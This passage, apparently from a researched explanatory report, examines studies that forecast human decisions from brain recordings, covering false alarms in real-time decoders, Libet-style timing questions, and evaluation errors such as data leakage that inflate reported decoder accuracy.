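|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues (2011) | Single neurons, frontal cortex | 12 patients | Whether a finger movement is coming | 0.7 s | Over 80% |
| Perez and colleagues (2015) | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 6 patients | Left or right turn | 1 to 5.5 s, depending on the patient | 64% to 82% in each patient's best half second |
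| Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019) | fMRI | 14 volunteers | Which of two patterns to imagine | Up to 11 s | Above chance (50%) |
| Noel and colleagues (2025) | Single neurons, motor cortex | 1 paralysed person | When the person intends to move | About 0 s | Not a test of forecasting |

The single-neuron study described at the start through Lavazza's account is *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011). The researchers recorded 1,019 neurons and found that more and more of them changed their activity over about 1.5 seconds before the reported decision. The 0.7 seconds in the table is shorter because a decoder needs enough of these changes to be accurate. The neurons' activity also gave some information about which hand people would use. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action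 decisions*, activity increased more in neurons on the side of the brain opposite the hand that moved.

The accuracy of over 80% comes from 256 neurons in one region. The researchers recorded an average of only 85 neurons per patient across all regions, so the 256 almost certainly come from several patients. A decoder can combine these neurons after the experiment by aligning their activity to each person's reported decision time. A forecast for one person would almost certainly have had fewer neurons to work with.

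Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues recorded from a different region, the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Their participant was paralysed but had an implant that detected attempts to move the hand and stimulated the muscles to carry them out. This let the researchers separate the intention to move from the movement itself. Neurons in the motor cortex fired at about the time when the participant reported intending to move. This is compatible with Fried and colleagues' findings, because activity may change earlier in regions that prepare a movement than in the region that commands it. The lead time therefore depends partly on where the electrodes are. The study had only one participant, so the result may not hold for other people.

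In the imagery study, Roger Koenig-Robert and Joel Pearson asked people in a scanner to choose which of two striped patterns to imagine. Activity in visual, frontal and subcortical regions contained information about the choice up to 11 seconds before people indicated that they had decided, though 11 seconds was the earliest successful result and not a typical one. Patterns of activity in the visual cortex resembled those that appear when people actually see the stripes. The researchers suggest that faint traces of an image arise spontaneously and influence which one people choose. People may instead briefly picture one of the patterns while making up their minds, in which case some of the thinking was conscious before they reported a decision.

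In *Preconscious Prediction of a Driver's Decision Using Intracranial Recordings*, Perez, Mukamel and colleagues had patients decide whether to turn left or right at junctions in a driving simulator. A coloured signal showed which key turned the car left and which turned it right, but it appeared only at the junction, so patients could not prepare a particular hand movement before then. If a decoder detected the choice earlier, it was detecting more than preparation to move one hand.

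The researchers divided the last six seconds before each reported decision into 12 half-second windows. For each window, they trained a decoder on fast rhythmic activity at two electrodes, which they chose using only the training trials. Every patient had at least one window in which the decoder beat chance after correction for the 12 tests. The abstract describes predictions "up to 5.5 sec" ahead with accuracy "up to 82.4%". The first figure is the earliest successful window in any patient, and the second is the best accuracy in any window of any patient, so together they don't mean 82.4% accuracy at 5.5 seconds. The median patient's earliest successful window was 4.5 seconds ahead.

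Picking each patient's best window inflates the decoder's accuracy. Patients completed between 36 and 67 trials, and about 30% of those had one direction blocked and did not count. On 40 trials with two equally common turns, someone who guessed separately in each of 12 windows would get about 63% in the best one. The lowest best score for any patient was only slightly higher, at 64.3%, though 82.4% is well above what guessing would give. Accuracy can also be high because a patient favors one direction. One patient turned left on only 32% of the free trials, so always predicting "right" would have been correct 68% of the time. The permutation tests account for this, but the percentages are uncorrected.

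Perez and colleagues compared the decoder with predictions based only on past turns. Predicting each turn from the previous one was right 55.2% of the time on average, and predicting it from the turn two back was right 55.6% of the time. Neither result was statistically significant in any patient. They concluded that past decisions did not significantly affect the choices, but with so few trials, they could easily have missed a moderate habit of switching. They did not test whether adding the brain recordings to a model that already included past turns improved its predictions.

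When one side was blocked, patients pressed the wrong key and crashed into the obstacle about 24% of the time, mostly when the keys were reversed. If they made similar mistakes on free trials, some of the turns used as labels were not the ones they had chosen, which would tend to lower the decoder's accuracy. On blocked trials, the decoder succeeded in only one window of one patient, perhaps because there was no free choice to predict or because there were too few trials to train it.

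The long lead time depends on when patients said they decided. The clock took 18 seconds to go round, and patients reported the time only after turning. In the one trial that Perez and colleagues describe in full, the patient reported the decision 11 seconds after it happened. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that patients may also have reported when they became sure of a choice, not when they first leaned towards it. They argue that the report is still a reasonable guide, because Fried and colleagues found fewer responsive neurons when they moved the reported time back by more than 200 milliseconds. But that result relates reports to brain activity in a much simpler task, and patients driving towards a junction may still have had a conscious leaning several seconds before the time they reported.

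The junction came into view only about six seconds before the average decision. When a patient decided four seconds after seeing it, a signal 5.5 seconds before the decision occurred 1.5 seconds before the junction appeared. But patients knew that another junction was coming, and may already have favoured one side and looked towards it. Perez and colleagues did not record eye movements, and they note that consistent glances to the left or right before a decision could have produced the signal.

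## Forecasting in real time

In the driving simulator study that predicted turns, the researchers knew when each patient had decided, so they could give their decoder exactly the six seconds before that moment. A live system must work without that information. It has to check repeatedly whether a decision is coming, and it will sometimes predict one when none is coming.

Suppose a woman presses a button about once every 20 seconds, and a decoder judges each second of her EEG separately. It recognises 80% of the seconds that lead up to a press and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In an hour she presses 180 times, and the decoder catches 144 of those presses. But the hour also contains 3,420 seconds with no press coming, and 5% of those is 171. The share of alarms that are right is

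144 / (144 + 171) = 46%.

This calculation uses the earlier formula for positive forecasts, with a base rate of one in 20. If researchers tested the same decoder on equal numbers of seconds with and without a press, its accuracy would be 87.5%. If she pressed only once every five minutes, about 5% of the alarms would be right.

Libet's volunteers sometimes felt an urge to move and then suppressed it. *Predict or classify* points out that recordings time-locked to button presses leave out these occasions. A live system will encounter them, and any alarm it raises then will count as false, even if the person was about to move.

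### The same decoders, watching continuously

*Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner, 2026) measures how much a decoder's performance drops when it has to monitor EEG continuously. The researchers want to detect when a stroke patient is about to move an arm, so that a robotic exoskeleton can help. Fourteen healthy people reached for a button whenever they liked, after at least five seconds of rest. The researchers first tested three types of decoder on selected one-second stretches of EEG, half from before the movement and half ending just after it began. All three had a median accuracy above 84%.

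They then ran the decoders through each recording, starting four seconds before the movement, with a new judgement every 0.05 seconds. A trial counted as correct only if the first detection came between 0.75 seconds before the movement and 0.15 seconds after it. By this measure, the decoders were right on only 35% to 57.5% of trials.

Repetition could explain much of the drop. Each trial has about 65 judgements before the permitted period starts, and a single false alarm spoils the trial. If each judgement had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 73% of trials would be spoiled. The real figure would be lower for the same 2%, because neighbouring stretches of EEG share most of their data, but accuracy on single stretches doesn't show how false alarms add up over a trial.

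Kueper and colleagues reduced early alarms by combining two types of decoder and requiring two positive judgements in a row, which raised the median to 65%. Adding the third decoder cut early alarms further, but the combination of three did no better overall than the best single decoder. Alarms at random moments, at the most favourable rate, would be right on about 9% of trials, so the decoders were clearly detecting something. But they were tested on a replay of old recordings that all ended in a movement, so the test did not include long periods without movement.

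### The figures a live study needs

A decoder that signals constantly will catch every movement, so a hit rate means little without a false alarm rate. *Novel Time-Series Forecasting Method to Enhance Accuracy of Real-Time EEG Detection* (2026) reports that its method detected 85.9% of movements, on average 182 milliseconds before they began. The researchers assessed only trials in which people moved, and they acknowledge that they therefore could not report false positives. They still give a "false positive rate" of 14.1%, but this appears to be the share of movements without a correctly timed detection, since it and the hit rate add up to 100%.

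False alarms per minute are more informative than the percentage of windows with a false alarm. A 5% rate means about three false alarms a minute if the decoder runs once a second, but about 30 if it runs ten times a second. A study should also report the lead time at the moment of the alarm, and how many movements the same number of alarms would have caught if placed at random times.

Crell, Kostoglou and colleagues (2025), in *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs*, report most of the information needed for these comparisons. Nine people clenched a fist at their own pace, about once every 3.9 seconds. With a limit of one false alarm a minute, the decoder detected 31.8% of the movements on average. A limit of 0.5 reduced this to 22.3%, and a limit of two raised it to 39.1%. Results varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of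 almost 30 percentage points.

However, a detection counted as a hit if it came between half a second before the movement began and one second after, so some hits may not have been forecasts. These windows cover about 38% of the recording, which makes it easier for random alarms to count as hits. With the limit of one false alarm a minute, the decoder raised nearly six alarms a minute, about five of them correct. It did much better than the same number of random alarms, which would have caught about 13% of the movements, with three or four false alarms a minute. But the researchers set each person's threshold on the same recording they used for scoring, which inflates the result.

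How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the use. In rehabilitation, according to *Comparison of Classifier Calibration Schemes for Movement Intention Detection* (2025), it may be worth accepting more of them to catch more movements, although too many could weaken patients' sense of control. The false-alarm rate also depends on what people do between movements. *Don't put words in my mouth* (2025) found that hearing speech could falsely activate decoders meant to detect a person's own speech, and a rate measured in a silent room would not include these errors.

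Researchers disagree about how early a detector can be reliable. Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals*, detected reaching movements about half a second before they began. Jeay-Bizot (2026), in the dissertation *From intention to action*, compared brain activity before voluntary decisions with activity from a matched control, and could tell them apart well only very close to the movement. Earlier studies had often compared the seconds before a movement with an earlier baseline period. Brain activity changes gradually, so these two periods can differ even when neither contains a sign of a decision.

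### A device that moves too soon

A real-time prediction can be right about the action and still come at the wrong moment. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded single neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of two paralysed people. This region, towards the back of the brain, helps plan movements. One participant played a virtual piano through a decoder that turned her attempted finger movements into notes, and she reported that sometimes the keys "just automatically hit themselves".

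To find out why, the researchers told participants which of two movements to make, a shrug or a squeeze of the hand, and let them choose when. Participants used Libet's clock to report when they felt the urge to move. The neurons' activity changed right after the instruction and settled about halfway between the patterns for resting and for moving. It then rose steeply hundreds of milliseconds before the urge. A simple linear decoder compares the current activity with the resting and moving patterns, so it was close to its threshold during the whole wait and could easily trigger too soon.

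In a second experiment, one participant chose before each trial whether to take part, without knowing which movement it would involve. She took part about 65% of the time. The planning activity appeared after the instruction when she took part, but was absent or quickly faded when she opted out. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the activity before an urge results from an earlier choice to do the task. On this view, a device that moves before the person feels the urge carries out a decision she has already made, but at a time she has not yet chosen.

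Their fix is a hidden Markov model, which uses the sequence of recent signals to infer which of several states the brain is in. It can treat "waiting with a plan" as a separate state and trigger the device only when the state changes to "moving". With a version designed for their task, the decoded movements matched the times when participants reported intending to move. The researchers showed this on existing recordings and left studying what it is like to use such a device to future work.

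The fix deliberately gives up lead time. Placing the electrodes in the motor cortex may have a similar effect, since Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) found in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that neurons there fired at about the time of the reported intention. A device driven by those neurons may be less likely to act before its user intends it to, but it would leave little time for forecasting.

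### Predicting the hand in a game

Live forecasting is easier when the moment of action is fixed. In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (2012), Maoz, Ye and colleagues had epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes play matching pennies. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an opponent each raised a hand. The patient won ten cents if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same one.

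Two patients played against an experimenter who received live forecasts. Half a second before the signal to move, a tone in one of the experimenter's ears indicated which hand to raise. The forecasts were right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for the other, whose decoder used settings from earlier patients. At 72%, a patient would lose about $2.20 of her $5 stake in a 50-round game. Each patient played three games, so if all 150 rounds counted, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 65% to 79% and 55% to 71%.

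The researchers also simulated a more powerful version of the system on saved recordings from seven patients. Its accuracy averaged 83% close to the signal, and 92% if it could skip the 30% of rounds on which it was least confident. For the two patients who had played against live forecasts, the simulation scored 81% and 90% at the same half-second lead. Maoz and colleagues attribute the gain to tracking more brain signals at once, which their live system lacked the computing power to do. That explanation is plausible, but the live scores are stronger evidence because the system made those forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

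The decoder had no access to the patients' earlier choices, and the study does not report how well those choices alone would have predicted the next one. In the scanning study by Soon and colleagues, a rule based on the volunteers' last press was right 64% of the time. If these patients were equally predictable, the experimenter could have done about as well against the second patient using only her last move. The patients also had five seconds to decide and did not report when they decided, so many may have consciously chosen a hand well before the forecast.

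More recent live systems can follow a choice as it develops. Peixoto (2021) describes a decoder that updated its prediction every 10 milliseconds while two monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving. *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, a talk abstract by Maoz, reports a live system that decodes a person's commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before a movement. Participants say they are already aware of their decision by then.

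### A duel with the detector

None of these forecasts reached the person they were about. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues changed that in 2016 with an experiment that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a duel between person and computer. Ten people won a point if they pressed a floor button with a foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. Lavazza adds that they could press whenever they liked after about two seconds.

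In the first stage, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a decoder that detected the readiness potential. In the second and third stages, the decoder turned the light red when it predicted a press. Sensors on the calf recorded when the muscles first became active. The approximate results were:

| Outcome | Random red lights | Red lights from the decoder |
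|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 67% | 33% |
| Pressed after the light turned red | Very rare | 20% |
| Began to move but stopped in time | Very rare | 15% |
| Light turned red, no sign of movement | About a third | About a third |

The first stage includes the comparison with random alarms that most studies lack. Random red lights almost never came on just as someone was starting to move, while the decoder's did so in about 35% of trials. But the last row is ambiguous, because the person may have cancelled the movement before any muscle responded, or may not have been about to move at all. The decoder's red lights were right only about half the time if all those trials were false alarms, but nearly every time if all were early cancellations.

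In 40% of trials, the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever went on to move, which suggests that they had cancelled. This isn't conclusive, because silent trials continued until the person pressed the button, so a false alarm could fall shortly before a press by coincidence. But the EEG also showed a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain rhythms, in the ambiguous trials and not when the light turned red at random. So at least some of the ambiguous trials were probably cancellations.

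The researchers put the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If the light turned red later than that, people could not avoid starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of 130 milliseconds from a different method. Both intervals must include the time people need to notice a signal and react to it, so the true point of no return in the brain may be closer to the movement than either estimate. It also varies from trial to trial.

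These results are discouraging for forecasters. When people pressed despite the red light, it had usually come on after their muscles were active, so the computer had detected a movement in progress. Its earlier alarms were forecasts, but people could still avoid pressing. The Berlin researchers therefore warned against letting such signals trigger critical actions, because acting sooner takes away time in which the person could have reconsidered.

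### Telling people what they are about to do

The red light in effect signalled to people that they were about to press, and they were penalised if they did. *Decoding and predicting intentions* proposed live feedback to learn whether people can still reverse a decision after a decoder has predicted it.

Someone who wants to beat the decoder could try to hide the signal or change the action. Hiding the signal seems hard. *Suppress Me if You Can* found no evidence that people could shrink their readiness potential while still moving voluntarily, even though they saw its size after every movement and tried to make it as small as possible. Maoz reports that participants had only a limited ability to steer their motor-cortex activity, even when this would have helped them win. Changing the action is much easier, at least until the last 200 milliseconds before the movement.

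A forecast of left or right is even easier to defeat. Suppose a decoder predicts which hand a woman will choose one second ahead, with 70% accuracy when she cannot see the forecast. The researchers then show her the forecast and pay her to do the opposite. If she always succeeds, accuracy falls to zero. If she defies the forecast half the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway, it falls to 35%. In both cases, the decoder still predicts with 70% accuracy what she would have done without seeing the forecast.

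Defeating a displayed forecast would not prove that the participant has free will. A simple machine wired to press whichever button the screen does not name would defeat every such forecast, yet anyone who knew the wiring could predict its presses perfectly.

The test could measure how long a person can still reverse a choice after a decoder has detected it. The researchers would show the participant the forecast at different times before the action and find the latest time at which she could still do the opposite. They would also need to show some forecasts chosen by coin toss. If she fails equally often with both kinds of forecast when they appear 150 milliseconds before the action, she may be too slow to read the screen and switch hands. If she fails more often with the decoder's forecasts, the decoder has probably detected a preparation that is hard to undo.

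Some forecasts are used to prevent the decisions they predict. For example, a tone might warn a gambler when brain activity suggests a risky bet is coming. If the gambler then doesn't bet, researchers cannot tell whether the warning prevented the bet or the forecast was wrong. To measure how often the forecasts are right, they would have to randomly withhold the tone on some occasions when they predict a bet, and see whether the gambler places it.

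## Testing errors that inflate accuracy

Researchers test most decoders on saved recordings, where, unlike in a live forecast, every outcome is already known, and information about the test cases can reach a decoder while they are still building it. This is called leakage, and it usually makes a decoder look more accurate than it will be on new data. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found leakage in 329 papers from 17 fields.

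Most measurements of how much these errors inflate accuracy come from studies that use brain recordings to diagnose illnesses or estimate traits, not to predict decisions. The same errors can occur in decision studies, although some matter less when each person chooses each option many times.

### Choosing features on all the data

Suppose a volunteer presses a button 40 times in an fMRI scanner, 20 times with each hand, and the scans cover 10,000 voxels but contain only noise. About ten voxels will differ between left and right presses at p < 0.001 by chance. If the researchers pick those ten voxels before cross-validation, their decoder will get more than 90% of the test presses right, because the voxels happen to fit all 40 presses, including the ones in each test group. The same decoder would get 50% of new presses right.

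Researchers can fix this by choosing the voxels again in every round of cross-validation, using only the training presses. A permutation test also reveals the mistake, but only if they repeat the selection after each shuffle, because accuracy on the shuffled data will then exceed 90% too.

Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effect on real scans. They used fMRI recordings of young people at rest to predict their age, their score on a reasoning test and their attention problems. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in one data set of roughly 400 to 600 participants:

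| Predicted | Features chosen on training data | Features chosen on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Leakage made a useless model for predicting attention problems look better than a properly tested model for predicting reasoning. It hardly affected the prediction of age, where the real signal was strong. This pattern is worrying for research on choices, where signals are usually weak. Leakage did the least harm in the largest data set, which had almost 8,000 children, probably because researchers would select much the same features from any large part of it.

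The inflation also depends on how few features researchers keep. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, tried to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy people in three EEG data sets. When they used all the data to narrow several hundred features down to ten, accuracy rose by 8.7 percentage points on average. In a different analysis that kept half the features, the increase was negligible.

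### The retracted suicide study

In 2017 Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a model could identify suicidal young people from fMRI scans with 91% accuracy. The model used brain responses to words related to death and suicide. It correctly classified 15 of 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of 17 without them, according to The Neurocritic's *Can a Computer Algorithm Identify Suicidal People from Brain Scans* (2017).

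The psychologist Timothy Verstynen reread the paper in 2020 and thought, from its description of how Just and colleagues had chosen their features, that information from the held-out participants might have reached the model. Konrad Kording tried to replicate the result and could not, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023). The two submitted a critique to the journal in the summer of 2020. According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, the critique found that the model had no predictive power without the leakage from feature selection.

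Just and colleagues retracted the paper on 6 April 2023. They confirmed in the notice that their method was flawed and had overestimated the accuracy, because the features "were tuned to that particular dataset". They said they would test the approach again on new data. Dukart and colleagues (2021), including Simon Eickhoff, had already published a critique calling for stricter cross-validation and replication in held-out data. Eickhoff told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to keep the paper online alongside the critiques.

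The model classified people by whether they had suicidal thoughts at the time. According to the journal's press release, reproduced by Scimex, the method could also distinguish those who had already attempted suicide from those who had not. Even if sound, these results would not have been forecasts of a decision, because neither comparison concerns what someone will do later. The same is true of a newer study by Just's team, described in PsyPost's *How mindreading AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*, which compared 89 young adults who were having suicidal thoughts with 65 healthy ones.

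### Tuning on the test data

Researchers must choose the decoder settings that training does not determine, such as the number of features, the length of the time window and the size of the penalty on the weights. If they try several settings and report the best test score, they have used the test data to build the decoder.

Suppose researchers try ten decoder settings on the same 100 button presses, and none is better than guessing. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard errors above 50%, or about 58%. Scores from similar decoders tend to rise and fall together, so picking the best would inflate accuracy by less than this.

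Trying many decoders and reporting only the best can inflate accuracy a lot when data are scarce. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) took fMRI scans of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no decoder should have beaten 50%. He then ran almost 50 decoders that differed only in standard choices, such as how much to smooth the images. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best score rose to 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

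Deciding when to stop training is a less obvious form of tuning. A neural network learns by going through the training data many times, and researchers usually stop when its performance on a separate set of data no longer improves. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, tested what happens if that set is also the test set. They trained four kinds of network to detect Parkinson's disease, detect dementia, and tell left from right fist movements. Networks with a separate stopping set were more accurate in only 26 of 120 comparisons on identical test data. This may be partly because those networks had fewer people to learn from.

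The mistake also changed which network seemed best. When Del Pup and colleagues tested on one person at a time and used that person's data to decide when to stop training, a fairly large network ranked first at detecting the two diseases, with a median accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's. When they used separate data to make that decision, the smallest of the four networks did best.

The remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another. For 100 button presses it works like this:

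1. Divide the presses into ten groups and set one group aside for testing.
2. Divide the other 90 presses into nine groups. For each candidate setting, train on eight groups and score on the ninth, until each of the nine has served once for scoring. Choose the features afresh each time.
3. Take the setting with the best average score and train a new decoder with it on all 90 presses.
4. Test this decoder once on the ten presses set aside.
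5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other groups set aside, and average the ten test scores.

With 20 candidate settings, this means training 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800 decoders to choose settings and ten more for the test. The chosen setting may differ between rounds, so the final score describes the procedure rather than any one decoder. Nested cross-validation does not prevent inflated accuracy if researchers look at the final score, change the procedure and start again. To guard against this, they can set aside some data in a "lockbox" and use it only once, for the final test.

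The extra computing is often manageable. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, ran a nested procedure on fMRI scans of 871 people from 17 sites, holding out one whole site at a time. This took about an hour on one graphics processor. They used the procedure to audit a system for detecting autism, and its balanced accuracy fell from a reported 99.9% to 63.2% after they closed five leaks.

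Most of the loss, 36 points, came from removing two questionnaires. In both, the "diagnosis" was whether the sum of the answers passed a threshold, so the model had been given the information that determined the diagnosis. The same error can occur in research on decisions if a filter mixes the brain's response to a button press into the signal recorded before the press.

### Neighbouring moments on both sides

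To get more training data, researchers often cut recordings into short windows. Suppose they divide the two seconds before each of 100 presses into 20 windows and randomly assign the resulting 2,000 windows to training and test sets. Almost every press will have windows in both sets. Posture and the contact between electrodes and skin hardly change within two seconds, so a flexible decoder can match a test window to its press and output the label it learned for that press. *CoupleFlow* (2026) describes this problem in decoders that infer which of two speakers a listener is attending to, since the attended side stays the same throughout a trial.

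Slower changes cause trouble when an experiment presents each condition in long blocks. People relax or become drowsy and electrodes shift, so two windows from the same block resemble each other whatever the person is doing. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, used EEG from 74 people to tell whether they were doing an easier or a harder memory task. The accuracy of one decoder depended heavily on how they split the data:

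| Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the first part, test on the later parts | 65.9% |
| Hold out one whole part at a time | 69.8% |
| Ten consecutive segments, ignoring the parts | 81.8% |
| Ten random groups of two-second windows | 85.2% |

The first split underestimates accuracy because it leaves only a third of the data for training. The second is a fairer comparison, and random splitting gave accuracy 15 points higher than it did. Random splitting raised a simpler decoder's accuracy by only about four points, so a faulty split can also make researchers choose the wrong method.

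Schroeder and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which White and Power reassigned the labels of half the blocks at random. The accuracy of their randomly split tests did not fall, because the decoders were recognising blocks. A permutation test that shuffles single windows would not reveal this, because it breaks up the blocks, so researchers need to shuffle the labels of whole blocks instead.

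*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data at the boundaries between sessions, blocks or people, but that does not always solve the problem. In one data set that Schroeder and colleagues used, people did all the repetitions of one difficulty level in a row on any given day. Accuracy was about ten points higher within a single day than across three days, even when whole parts were held out. If difficulty and time of day change together, no split can separate their effects, and the experimenters should have mixed the conditions.

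A similar doubt applies to *Align and Fuse*, a study of recognising pictures with the help of EEG. In one data set, people saw all 50 pictures of a category in succession. An EEG decoder was 63.5% accurate when the data were split randomly into training and test sets, but 42.2% accurate when it was trained on the first 40 pictures of each category and tested on the last five. Even the lower figure may be too high, because people saw the test pictures only moments after training pictures of the same category.

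In other datasets, how the trials are split hardly affects accuracy. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) covers 23 tasks recorded with infrared light, which measures blood oxygen in the brain. Testing on consecutive blocks of trials instead of shuffled ones lowered average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), mixing sessions or blocks raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Experiments with button presses should be fairly safe if researchers keep all the data from each press on the same side of the split, because left and right presses alternate often enough that slow changes in the signal affect both. Soon and colleagues went further and tested on whole five-minute runs.

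### The same person on both sides

People's EEG differs in stable ways, so a decoder can learn to recognise individuals. If the outcome is a fixed property of a person, such as a diagnosis, recognising the person is enough to get it right. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, tested the same kind of classifier twice, first with two-second windows split at random and then with whole people held out. Racz and Csukly did the same for schizophrenia, using ten-second windows:

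| Data | Windows split at random | People held out |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD, 121 children (Aggul) | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's, 149 adults (Aggul) | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Schizophrenia, 84 young people (Racz and Csukly) | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Schizophrenia, 28 adults (Racz and Csukly) | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| Schizophrenia, 77 adults (Racz and Csukly) | 94.4% | 64.9% |

Aggul's figures are balanced accuracies. Of Racz and Csukly's three data sets, the one with 28 adults had both the highest score under random splitting and the largest drop. They also found that random splitting raised the accuracy of a newer type of model, trained beforehand on a vast amount of other EEG, by 22.5 points on average.

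Racz and Csukly also screened 95 published papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but six papers reported results from both kinds of split on the same data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% with leakage to 88% without it.

Recognising the person helps a decoder much less with left and right button presses, because everyone makes both. Del Pup and colleagues found a much smaller gap for fist movements than for diseases. But people often differ in how often they choose each option. Suppose half the players in a gambling study bet on 80% of rounds and the other half on 20%. Bets then make up 50% of all rounds, but a decoder that only recognises each player from the EEG would be right 80% of the time. On new players, it would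 be right 50% of the time. Testing on players who were left out of training prevents this inflation. Researchers who want a decoder for players they already know can instead compare its accuracy with that of always guessing each player's more common choice.

Accidental duplicates have a similar effect. When Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated 20% of the participants in a data set, the correlation for attention problems rose by 0.28. Having relatives in both the training and test data added at most 0.04, even in a sample made up entirely of twins. Mistakenly using all the data, instead of only the training data, to remove the influence of background variables from the scans lowered the scores. Leakage can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and researchers cannot tell by how much without rerunning the analysis correctly.

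### How 24 songs became 10,000

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, reported identifying hit songs with 97% accuracy from "neurophysiologic" responses. They played 33 listeners 24 songs chosen by a streaming service, which had classed 13 as hits, with more than 700,000 plays each, and 11 as flops. The songs were already out, so the study classified past successes rather than forecasting new ones.

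The listeners wore heart-rate sensors, and the researchers did not record brain activity. A commercial platform converted the heart data into a score called "immersion", which its makers interpret as a sign of attention and emotional response in the brain. The paper lists the company behind the platform among its affiliations. Merritt and colleagues averaged the scores across listeners and used each song's average immersion and a measure of its lowest-immersion moments. This gave them 24 cases, one per song, regardless of how many people listened.

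A simple logistic model with these two measures identified 69% of hits and 62% of flops. Always answering "hit" would have been right for 54% of the songs. Merritt and colleagues considered 24 cases too few for machine learning, so they generated 10,000 synthetic songs with the same statistical properties as the real ones. They trained a combination of models on half of the synthetic songs, and it correctly classified 97.2% of the other half and 23 of the 24 real songs.

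Each real song had on average about 400 synthetic counterparts, spread over the training and test halves, so the test songs resembled the training songs far more closely than any new song would. About 98% of the weight in the combination went to a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a song by finding the three most similar songs in the training data and is therefore well suited to exploiting near-copies. Logistic regression, which doesn't compare a song with individual training songs, received no weight.

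Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this criticism in a commentary published by Princeton University. They reanalysed Merritt and colleagues' public data and found that the model was little better than random without the error. With the synthetic songs included, they could reach 100% accuracy. They also objected that the paper uses the words "neural" and "brain" 70 times but "heart" and "cardiac" only five times. Studies predicting premature birth had made the same mistake of enlarging the data before splitting them.

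The model's correct classification of 23 real songs does not validate its reported accuracy, because the synthetic training data came from those same songs. Merritt and colleagues conceded in the paper that they had no outside songs to test and that their model "might have overfitted the data". They defended synthetic data as a standard approach when large samples are unavailable. This approach can be reasonable if researchers first set some real songs aside, generate synthetic songs only from the rest, and test on the songs they set aside.

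### Error bars in small samples

A test with only a handful of real songs would be free of this leak but very imprecise. Varoquaux estimated how far a cross-validated accuracy can be from the true one when there are two equally common outcomes:

| Cases | Typical error range |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The measured accuracy has about a 5% chance of being too high by more than the stated amount, and the same chance of being too low by more than that. At 100 cases, the range is wider than the ±7 points that the binomial formula gives, partly because training the decoder adds variation. The cases must also be independent. Aggul had more than 15,000 windows of EEG from children with and without ADHD, but the windows came from only 121 children, and the uncertainty depended mainly on the number of children.

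Researchers often estimate the error range for a decoder's accuracy from how much accuracy varies between the groups in cross-validation. Varoquaux found that this range is too narrow, at best about 70% of its proper width, because the decoders tested on different groups share training data.

The effect of leakage also varies more in small samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 children and allowed relatives to appear in both the training and test sets, the correlation between predicted and actual reasoning scores changed by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

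Small samples inflate published accuracy even when every test is done correctly. If 20 teams each test a worthless signal on 30 cases, on average one team will score about 65% or more, and that team is the most likely to publish. In the 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux collected, the median number of cases was 89, and smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. This could be because of selective publication, or because larger studies include more varied people, who are harder to classify. Varoquaux recommends comparing methods on several data sets, and admits that some of his own team's promising results did not hold up on new ones.

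## Whether a decoder works on new people, days and tasks

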